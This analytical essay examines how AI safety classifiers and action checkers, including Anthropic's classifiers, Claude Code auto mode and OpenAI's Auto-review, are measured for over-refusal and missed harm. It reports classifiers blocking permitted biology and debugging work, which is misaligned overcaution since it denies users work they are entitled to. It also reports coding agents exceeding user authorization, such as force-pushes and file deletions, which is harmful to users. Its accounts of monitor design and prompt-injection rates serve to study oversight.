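Developers estimate how much legitimate work a check blocks in two ways. They run the checker on a random sample of what users send and count the blocks, which gives the block rate on real traffic. They also run it on an *over-refusal test set*, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen process on a server.

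Real traffic has the right mix of subjects, but it isn't labeled, so somebody has to decide which blocks were wrong. Staff who read the conversations may not know enough chemistry to judge them, and a second model may make the same mistakes as the checker. Developers can avoid the problem by counting every block as wrong, which gives an upper limit on the number of false positives. That limit is useful when blocks are rare, but when they are common, it doesn't show whether the checker is inaccurate or many of the requests are dangerous.

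The other weakness is the choice of users. Sharma and colleagues sampled the free and Pro tiers of the chat app, so the 0.38% does not cover companies that use the model through the API. Blocks also change who is in the sample. If a biologist stops sending requests after a week of refusals, the measured block rate falls even though the checker is no better.

An over-refusal set contains only requests considered harmless, so every block counts as an error and no one has to label the blocks afterwards. But the people who build the set choose how many difficult cases to include, so a 5% block rate on it can't be converted into a block rate for users. They also decide what counts as harmless, and a company may decide differently. For example, the set might include a virology question that the company's rules prohibit.

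Developers also use such sets to adjust their checkers. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds with OR-Bench, an over-refusal set, and WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They picked the setting that caught the most attacks while adding at most five percentage points of refusals on OR-Bench and half a point on WildChat's longer conversations, with a further limit for single questions. A low block rate on either set therefore mostly reflects the limits they set. The 5,000 conversations from the app are better evidence, because the thresholds were not fitted to them.

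### The first generation: 19 conversations in 5,000

The 2025 system has two classifiers. One reads the user's input, and the other scores the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic in Anthropic's app. The researchers then wrote many more rules describing permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. The resulting chemical-weapons version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000.

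With broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same methods had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on the app's traffic, more than four times the rate with the narrower rules.

Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the 0.38-point rise as not statistically significant. Such claims are usually weak, and this comparison also seems to waste information. The published error bars treat the refusal rates with and without classifiers as two separate proportions. But both rates apparently come from the same 5,000 conversations, and a classifier that only blocks can't undo a refusal by the main model. If so, the rise consists of 19 conversations that the main model would have answered but the classifiers blocked.

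By this count, the 95% interval for added refusals runs from about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. The data support a claim that the classifiers added less than one percentage point of refusals on this traffic, but not a claim of less than half a point. Per million conversations, that is 2,300 to 5,900 extra refusals, some of which may have been justified.

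The 23.7% computing overhead was an estimate based on 1,000 exchanges from the app. On average, an input had 19,323 tokens and an answer only 607, so about 97% of the text that the two classifiers processed was input. Nearly all of the overhead therefore came from having a second model read long inputs that the main model had to read anyway.

### The second generation: a probe, then a classifier

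*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by reusing the main model's activations. Its first stage is a probe that takes activations from every layer and computes a harm score after each token. The probe averages the scores over recent tokens so that one odd word can't trigger it.

Each example used to train such a probe has one label for the whole exchange. But a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that beginning as harmless. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. This weighting also penalizes confident false alarms in harmless exchanges.

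The researchers estimate that, for an open model with 27 billion weights, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the software sends the exchange to the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this job. This classifier reads the question and the answer together. The final score combines both stages:

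$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The researchers combine the scores because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and the pair resisted attacks better than either did alone.

In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so about 500 queries in a million were blocked. The first stage can be oversensitive because most of its false alarms lead to a little extra computation and no refusal. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so it would be a worse check for scientists if used alone. The overall rate of 0.05% doesn't show how much of this tendency remains in the combined system.

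### Why reading activations leaves the model alone

To produce the next token, the main model passes its activations from one layer to the next. The probe multiplies a copy of these activations by its own weights and sends the result to the surrounding software. Nothing goes back into the main model, so it computes the same activations and the same probabilities for the next token as it would without the probe.

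If the verdict is "allow", the user gets the same answer that the main model would have written without the check. A block changes what the user receives without changing the main model's capabilities.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that future versions might feed the classifier's signals into the main model's choice of words. The weights would still match, but the probe's score would influence the text even when nothing is blocked, so the argument above would no longer apply.

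Unlike a separate classifier, the probe also depends on the main model, because its weights are fitted to that particular model's activations. If the developer retrains the model, the same activation values may represent something else, and the old probe's catch rate and block rate become unreliable.

### How much better is 0.05% than 0.38%?

Anthropic describes the new rate as a refusal rate on harmless queries, down 87% from the first generation. The paper instead defines it as the share of all queries flagged during a *shadow deployment*, in which a checker normally runs on live traffic without acting on its verdicts. Nobody had first sorted the harmless queries from the harmful ones. The figure still isn't misleading, because it sets an upper limit on wrong flags. If the system flags 500 queries in a million, at most 500 of that million were flagged wrongly.

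The 87% reduction is harder to defend because the old rate is per conversation and the new one is per query. If each conversation contained five queries and blocks were independent, blocking 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.25% of conversations, which is just inside the interval for the first generation. Blocks probably cluster in a few conversations, so the share affected would be lower. The two systems also protected different models and applied different rules.

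In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues make a fairer comparison between their rebuilt version of the first-generation design and three successors. The columns for compute and serious weaknesses help explain why they did not choose the version with the fewest refusals.

| System | Queries refused per million | Compute (rebuilt first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts |
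|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design, rebuilt | 730 | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 380 | 150 | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence, no probe | 360 | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 500 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third, not by 87%. The final system refuses more queries than the two intermediate ones but costs far less to run. Luck could explain much of its lead in the last column. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the first generation's rate.

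The fall in added compute is large on any reading of the figures. If the old classifiers added 23.7% to the main model's compute, a system that needs 3.5% as much as they did should add about 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic quotes. But Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, which needs more compute than the model the old classifiers guarded, and the same checker adds a smaller percentage when the main model needs more compute.

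OpenAI has a similar two-stage system for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage looks for the topic rather than signs of an attack. They give no block rate for it. The cascade that Google DeepMind tested for Gemini sent fewer than one case in ten to its more expensive model, compared with 5.5% in Anthropic's system. Both figures measure how often the second stage runs, so they can't be used to rank the three companies by how much legitimate work their systems block.

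### How Fable's rates moved in one summer

Anthropic's rate of 500 refusals per million queries was soon out of date for its newest model. When the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, or fewer than 50,000 per million. The gap is too large to come mainly from counting sessions instead of queries. Anthropic had chosen to flag a much wider range of requests.

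In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test published under a pseudonym, gives an idea of what this meant. The tester put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5 and to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus answered all of them, and Fable's classifiers blocked 43:

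| Subjects | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions asked how natural selection would affect a population of giraffes. The rates are rough because each subject had only 15 questions. The true block rate for high-school biology could be as low as about 78%, and the data are too few to establish the write-up's claim that the classifiers blocked it more often than virology. The overall pattern still agrees with Anthropic's description.

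Anthropic calls the extra blocking a *safety margin*. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers, which would have deprived users in every other field of it. That is a reasonable argument for launching with a wide margin, but in making it Anthropic concedes that users lost permitted work. The reported loss also depends on what a company permits. A company that declares a whole subject off limits can report very few false positives in that subject, because nearly every block there is then correct under its rules. A company that claims no loss should therefore state the rules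 that were in force and report deliberate blocks of legitimate work separately.

### The July classifier

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 because of US export controls, and brought it back on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Amazon researchers had reported a technique for getting past the safeguards, and Anthropic trained the classifier to block it. According to Anthropic, the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

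Anthropic did not put a number on the cost, but an outside company measured part of it. Mercor makes tests of professional work for AI models and ran two of them on both versions. In Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, falls by about ten points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in one half of the test, where the model has to find faults from the records of a running system:

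| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, connecting software systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, finding faults from system records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

All four APEX-SWE scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which fits 300 attempts in each half of the test. Even if those attempts were only as informative as 100 independent ones, chance alone would rarely produce a drop of 19 points.

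Mercor does not report how many attempts the classifier flagged, and any estimate depends on how it scored them. If each flagged attempt counted as a failure and flagged attempts were otherwise typical, a flag rate of about 28% would explain the drop in fault-finding. If Opus 4.8 finished the flagged attempts and scored 45.3% on them, as it did on the whole test, the rate would have to be nearly 80%. The log would show the actual rate.

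The score on the debugging part of BridgeBench, a coding benchmark from the company BridgeMind, reportedly fell much further, from 86.2 to 25.9. That comparison scored every fallback as zero. If results on the other tasks did not change, the classifier must have flagged tasks worth about 70% of the earlier score. Counting fallbacks as failures overstates the loss for users of Anthropic's apps.

Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* describes an earlier BridgeBench claim that a Claude model had become worse, based on a drop in accuracy from 83.3% to 68.3%. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. Scores on the six tasks in both tests had barely changed. I would therefore need the list of tasks and the log of fallbacks for both dates before using the July figure as a measure of the classifier.

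By contrast, the software security company Endor Labs saw no safety refusals when it ran Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks. These tasks test whether a model writes safe code, which may be less likely to trigger a classifier than searching for flaws. A count of refusals can also miss fallbacks.

### August and September

On August 7, Anthropic released a new biology classifier for Fable 5. It had rewritten the rules to spell out harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework should now mostly get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Anthropic does not consider the model usable for professional biology research or drug development.

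The 85% is a relative reduction, so if biology caused 100 fallbacks before, it now causes 15. To work out how often users still lose the stronger model, a reader also needs to know how many biology requests there were. The average also covers very different users. A student may now see almost no fallbacks, while a virologist may see as many as before. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some of its models with more permissive safeguards, and their block rates need to be measured separately.

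Fable 5.1 followed in September. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who test models on programming tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, report that it "does security work now". It solved 58 of 63 runs, compared with 57 for Fable 5. A difference of one run is too small to show whether the checks blocked less legitimate work, and the model had also changed.

In June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that false positives might increase as the company refined its classifiers against new threats. Any report of a block rate should therefore give the date of the measurement and the version of the checker.

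### When to measure again

Any of these events should prompt a new measurement:

- **The developer retrains the checker or changes its rules or threshold.** Fable's biology classifier shows how far this can move the block rate while the main model stays the same.
- **The check covers a new subject or a new kind of attack.** The developer should then test the neighbouring legitimate work first. For the July classifier, that was debugging.
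- **The main model changes.** A probe may no longer fit its activations, and a separate classifier will face answers of a different style and length.
- **The response to a flag changes.** By August, Fable's biology requests fell back to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A better fallback model reduces the loss per flag even if the number of flags stays the same.
- **The product reaches new users.** A rate from a consumer chat app is a poor guide to a hospital or a chemistry department.
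- **Complaints or block rates shift without an announced update.** The checker runs on the company's servers, so customers may not learn of a change in any other way.

Customers can watch for unannounced changes by running the same harmless requests from their own work every week, with the same settings and number of attempts, and recording which model answered. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lets testers name a fallback model that takes over from Fable 5 only when a safety classifier declines a request. Running these requests once with this option and once without it shows separately how often the classifier declines them and how much worse the final answers are when it does.

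## Checks on the actions that coding agents take

When a checker blocks a chat model's answer, the user loses that answer, but the effect of blocking a coding agent's command varies. The agent may fail the whole task, or it may lose only a few seconds if it finds another way to do the same job, as it often can.

A coding agent works in a loop. The main model writes a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text such as a command for the computer's shell. The surrounding software runs the command and passes the output back to the model, which writes its next call. The model can't delete a file or send a message by itself, so the software can hold back any call until someone approves it, which was originally the user's job.

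### Why approval by a person wears out

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts by Anthropic's first count, and 97% by its count of August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless, but their settings are better evidence of it. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, often including any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

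The prompts also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the software to approve everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` allows whatever the script contains to run.

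*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without a close look.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a checker decides whether to approve the agent's actions. By November 2026, this was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

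Reads, searches and edits inside the project skip the check, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode disables broader rules that would let any program run, because they would exempt the most damaging commands from the check. The classifier checks everything else, including the handover when the agent delegates part of its job to a second agent.

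The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a language model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the model reads the same material again, now instructed to reason before it decides. Only the last instruction differs, so the software can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

In both stages the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose and also the tool output, where an attacker could have planted instructions. The company tried other combinations. Adding the prose and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Leaving out the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

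Because of this restriction, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since added a few facts about the agent's environment to the classifier's input. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the current state of the repository.

The agent receives the reason for a denial, along with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After repeated denials, Claude Code normally asks the user, but when it runs from a script there is no user to ask, so it ends the run. Automated benchmarks usually run it this way, so a series of false blocks that a user could resolve with a click would count as a failed task.

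### Auto mode's error rates

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%, so it cleared about 810 of 850 false alarms. It also raised the share of harmful actions that were missed, from 6.6% to 17% (95% interval roughly 9% to 30%) on the 52 real cases of overreach, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (*pull request*, a proposed change to shared code) but hadn't mentioned a force-push, which overwrites the shared history.

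Vague requests make a classifier far more likely to miss harmful actions and block harmless ones. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 server-administration requests that deliberately left the target or extent of the work unclear. The classifier checked 160 of the resulting actions, missing 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. Another 93 actions skipped the check because they were edits inside the project. Counting these, the miss rate was 81.0%. When the proper command was unavailable, agents often edited a file that recorded the state of a system.

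Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't see a contradiction. The rate of false blocks also depends on the workload. The 0.4% rate was measured on the everyday mix of work at one AI company, and a team that gives its agents loose instructions about shared servers should expect a higher one.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

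In 2026 Anthropic tested whether people do better. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving this command had no effect.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Both missed 110. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

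A gap of 75 points is too large to be due to chance, but it probably overstates the difference for developers working on their own systems, because the testers used a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The decline over a session may also have arisen partly because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The study reports no false positive rate for either side, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

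Data from real sessions show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may choose differently for risky work.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies first on a *sandbox*, a set of technical limits on what a command can reach. By default, the agent can edit files only in certain folders and has no network access. A checker called Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond those limits.

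*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

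The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* is also an agent, and it has more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It reads tool outputs and the coding agent's visible messages, but not the coding agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips the checker | Reads, searches, edits inside the project, actions under the user's narrow rules | Everything the sandbox permits |
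| What the checker sees | The user's messages, tool calls, some facts about the repository | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their outputs |
| When the software stops the agent | After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Blocks on ordinary work | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
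| Overreach caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |

The percentages can't be used to rank the two products, because each company used its own cases and counted something different. OpenAI's 0.9% comes from a 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so some of the denials in that 0.9% may have been correct.

A comparison that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, has a related weakness. In 720 attempts per model, no planted instruction succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With the checkers off, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but almost no attacks worked against the Claude models even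 without a checker.

### False blocks over a session

A rate of 0.4% adds up when an agent works for hours. If false blocks are independent, the chance of at least one in a session with 100 checked calls is

$$1-(1-0.004)^{100}\approx 0.33$$

With 500 checked calls it is about 87%. These figures are rough. It is unclear from Anthropic's description whether the 10,000 calls included some that skip the classifier. If they did, the rate per checked call is higher. Real blocks also tend to cluster, so they would affect fewer sessions but do more damage in each.

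If every false block ended the session, a third of the 100-call sessions would fail. Returning the denial to the agent makes the false-block rate tolerable because the agent can try again. By the retry formula, one wrong rejection does little harm if a later attempt is both correct and accepted. If the agent recovers from four in seven false blocks, a rough estimate from OpenAI's snapshot, the share of 100-call sessions with an unresolved one falls from 33% to about 16%. In many of those sessions, the user can approve the action. But seven denials are very little evidence (the 95% interval for the recovery rate runs from 18% to 90%), and some of them were probably correct.

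Retries help least when the classifier blocks an action because of the task itself. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries. So when the software stops an agent after three denials on legitimate work, the cause is almost certainly something the attempts have in common, such as a database migration that the user wanted.

The arithmetic also weakens a popular argument for auto mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing down legitimate tasks. A checker that blocked a random 0.4% of harmless calls would produce the same 10% if sessions averaged 26 checked calls, so someone has to read the denials to know whether they were useful.

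### What the checker replaces

Whether auto mode costs performance depends on what the user would otherwise do.

If the score counts only finished tasks, a checker can only delay or block the work of an agent that would otherwise run unchecked, unless the checker's reasons steer the agent towards a better solution. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when people had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review, and the model deleted the user's home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder. If a run like that counts as a failure even when the agent finishes the task, a checker that prevents the deletion raises the score.

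Auto mode removes most of the waiting for someone who has been approving each action by hand. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, so the whole system can do more in a day with the same main model. But a person who actually reads every command gives up some protection by switching to auto mode, and Anthropic says the 17% miss rate is "arguably a regression" for such users.

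Anthropic also reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users "ship about 25% more PRs". This figure isn't an estimate of auto mode's effect. The company doesn't say whom it compared these users with or over what period. If it compared them with colleagues who kept manual approval, those who switched may already have been the heaviest users or had more work that suits an unattended agent. If it compared them with their own earlier output, better models released in the meantime could explain part of the rise. The number of pull requests also doesn't show whether the changes were good, or whether agents had split the same work into smaller pieces.

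A developer can therefore truthfully say that the same checker slows an agent down and that it makes a team more productive. A claim about capabilities requires comparing the same agent with and without the checker. Both companies' accounts report how often the checker approves an action, but neither gives the number of tasks the agent finishes with the checker on and off.

### Studies that count finished tasks

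*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that test. It uses SABER, a set of tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a reasonable request does harm, such as leaking a password. In all the runs compared here, the agent's model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash.

| | No approval | Claude Code with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without harm | 57.4% | 44.0% |
| Caused harm | 19.7% | 14.8% |
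| Declined or paused before any harm | 9.1% | 18.3% |

A loss of 13.4 points is much larger than chance would explain, but it can't all be attributed to auto mode. The two columns come from different agent software, and Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier's usual model with one from OpenAI. A third arrangement, which ran inside Claude Code and blocked nothing, is a better control, though it did show the agent a summary of each command's effects and let the agent undo them. The agent completed 54.1% of the tasks with this arrangement, which suggests a loss of about ten points.

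Wu and colleagues also tested five other checkers, using the same software as in the run without approval. All five lowered safe completion, by 4.3 to 12.7 points. Each system ran each task only once, so the smallest of these losses could be due to chance.

Losses this large don't carry over to ordinary work, because every SABER task contains a hazard and refusing is the right response to some of them. On a second benchmark, in which the same request could run either a harmful or a harmless tool, auto mode blocked four of the 102 harmless versions and only four of the 102 harmful ones. The text of the command was identical in both versions, so the classifier had little information to tell them apart.

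The researchers' own checker, Caper, avoids this problem by running each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and judging what the command did. If Caper blocks the command, the software restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. Caper stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked one harmless version. Safe completion of the dangerous tasks rose from 17.6% without approval to 60.8%, because the agent often found a safe way to finish after a denial. On SABER, the same checker lowered safe completion by 8.8 points. Whether the same checker raises or lowers the same agent's performance depends heavily on the tasks.

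*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 96 of the ambiguous server-administration requests to compare an agent working alone with the same agent with a reviewer checking its commands. The reviewer saw only the user's words and each command, and it used the researchers' own model and instructions, not Anthropic's classifier.

| | Agent alone | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests: safely completed | 9 | 10 |
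| Original requests: unauthorized action | 15 | 10 |
| Clarified requests: safely completed | 21 | 32 |
| Clarified requests: unauthorized action | 14 | 25 |

On the clarified requests, which explained one confusing term, the reviewed agent finished more tasks but also did more damage, because it acted more often. It changed something in 58 runs, compared with 35 for the agent alone, and a similar share of those runs went wrong (43% and 40%). The reviewer may not be the cause, since the reviewed agent also had to state a goal and quote the user before each command, which could have made it more likely to act. A tester who looked only at completed tasks would have concluded that the check improved the agent. The median run also took about three times as long, 74 to 82 seconds instead of 25, and under a tight time limit this delay alone could make the reviewed agent finish fewer tasks than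 the agent alone.

Other studies measured the effect of restrictions that don't involve a second model. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Code on 100 tasks, running each three times with written safety instructions and three times without. Each task included one planted problem, such as an unsafe request. The agent completed all the legitimate work in 42.0% of runs with the instructions and 49.0% without. Dai and Wang see no evidence of a systematic reduction, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of three, so the data don't rule out a serious loss. Full success, which also required the agent to handle the planted problem correctly, rose from 21.7% to 35.0% with the instructions.

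*SkillGuard* (2026) enforced fixed permissions on add-on instructions for agents. Success on harmless tasks fell by 6.5% overall but didn't change on Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI, so a result for one agent may not hold for another.

### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would run Claude Code on ordinary, permitted work both in auto mode and without a check, using the same version and the same main model. Both conditions would use disposable containers, so that an unchecked mistake does no real harm. In the unchecked condition, the classifier would still log its verdicts without blocking any actions.

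The benchmark tasks have to include actions that the classifier checks. An agent that fixes a bug spends much of its time reading and editing files inside the project, and those actions skip the check. Auto mode could therefore pass a benchmark of bug fixes even if the classifier checked very few actions. Better tasks would have the agent install packages, push a branch to a shared server, query an internal service or change the structure of a test database.

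The test requests should also be as loosely worded as real ones. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorized, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. Explicit permission also gives the classifier clear evidence of consent, so a test with very precise prompts would probably underestimate the rate of false blocks.

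Suppose about 6% of outcomes change when the checker is added, mostly by chance. Testers then need around 740 tasks with five attempts each to show that the success rate stays within a one-point margin. They should score every stopped run twice, once as a failure, to represent unattended agents, and once after a simulated user has approved the legitimate action, to represent attended ones. A third condition, in which the agent learns only that the checker blocked its action, would show how much of any gain comes from the checker's written reasons.

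To compare auto mode with human approval, testers would need to assign real developers at random to auto mode or manual prompts. Anthropic could have done this when it changed the default, by giving the new setting to a random half of accounts and leaving the others as they were for a month. It would then have compared accepted changes, harmful actions and hours of human work between the two halves, keeping people who switched back in their original half. Because users would not have chosen their starting setting, a 25% difference between the halves would be an effect of the new default.

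## Checks on the code that agents write

An agent can write a wrong or insecure program even if every command it runs is one that an action checker should allow. Developers therefore also use a *verifier*, which judges whether the code itself is correct or secure. An accurate verifier can also improve the agent's programs, because the software that runs the agent can send a faulty program back to be fixed, or generate several versions and deliver the one the verifier rates best. This makes it harder to defend the claim that a check adds no capability when the check is a verifier than when it is a classifier that looks for chemical weapons.

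A web form that lets strangers read the customer database is both insecure and defective. Because security flaws can also be defects of this kind, limiting the verifier to security only partly separates safety from capability.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 reads pull requests written by people or by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It can search the whole repository and run code, so it can check how a change affects other parts of the program.

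OpenAI preferred precision to recall, because developers bypass a reviewer that is slow or raises too many false alarms. The reviewer should make the comments that maximize

$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the loss that a correct comment prevents, $C_{\text{verification}}$ is the effort of checking the comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the damage done by a wrong one. As an invented example, suppose a bug would take up an hour later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does further damage, through lost trust, equivalent to ten minutes. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. For a flaw that would take up ten hours, 2.5% is enough. A comment about a typo that saves two minutes is not worth making even if it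 is certainly right, because checking it takes five.

The formula values a comment by the trouble it saves, so a reviewer that follows the formula is designed to make a team more productive. Trębacz and colleagues claim a low "safety tax", meaning little or no loss. They also report that the reviewer prevented launch-blocking problems, so they can't be claiming that the system gains nothing.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. The author changes the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Because the reviewer doesn't comment on the other 64% of Codex's pull requests, it can raise or lower the share of good ones by at most 36 percentage points, a limit far too loose to support a claim that the share doesn't change.

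A code change made after a comment does not prove that the comment identified a real fault. The author may have accepted a suggestion that was only a matter of taste, or complied because it was quicker than arguing. Authors often have Codex make the change, and an agent may follow a mistaken comment as readily as a correct one. Some authors would have changed the line anyway. Authors can also ignore correct comments, so an unchanged line does not prove that the comment was wrong.

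A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code would be better evidence. A company could also generate comments on every pull request, show them on a random half, and count the bug fixes that each half needs later. Trębacz and colleagues have seen fewer such fixes since the reviewer came into use, but they give no figures, and better coding models could have had the same effect.

Because the reviewer and the writer are the same underlying model, they may share blind spots. When OpenAI gave the reviewer less compute, its recall on known bugs fell faster for code written by Codex than for code written by people. The test contained only bugs that people had confirmed, so it doesn't cover bugs that both the reviewer and the people missed.

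### What comments do to an agent's score

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second model's comments can improve a coding agent's results. Every five or ten steps, a critic model read the record of the agent's work and wrote advice for the next steps. They tested six agents on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified without changing the agents' weights. With trained critics of only 4 or 8 billion weights, the scores rose by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most, going from 21.6% to 37.6%. A checksum of its weights would have stayed the same even though its score rose by nearly three-quarters.

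Some of this gain came from agents submitting patches more often rather than from good judgement about code. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in only 36% of its runs without a critic and in 83% with one. The researchers also had the software remind agents to submit when they were running out of steps. A fixed reminder might have produced part of the gain without any verdict from a critic.

A strong critic may end up writing much of the agent's code. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 8.8% to 26.8% when Claude Opus 4.6 gave it only general advice, and to 40.6% when Opus could also suggest specific code. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks with these detailed comments, Qwen copied more than 30% of the lines of its final patch from Opus, compared with one task when Opus gave only general advice.

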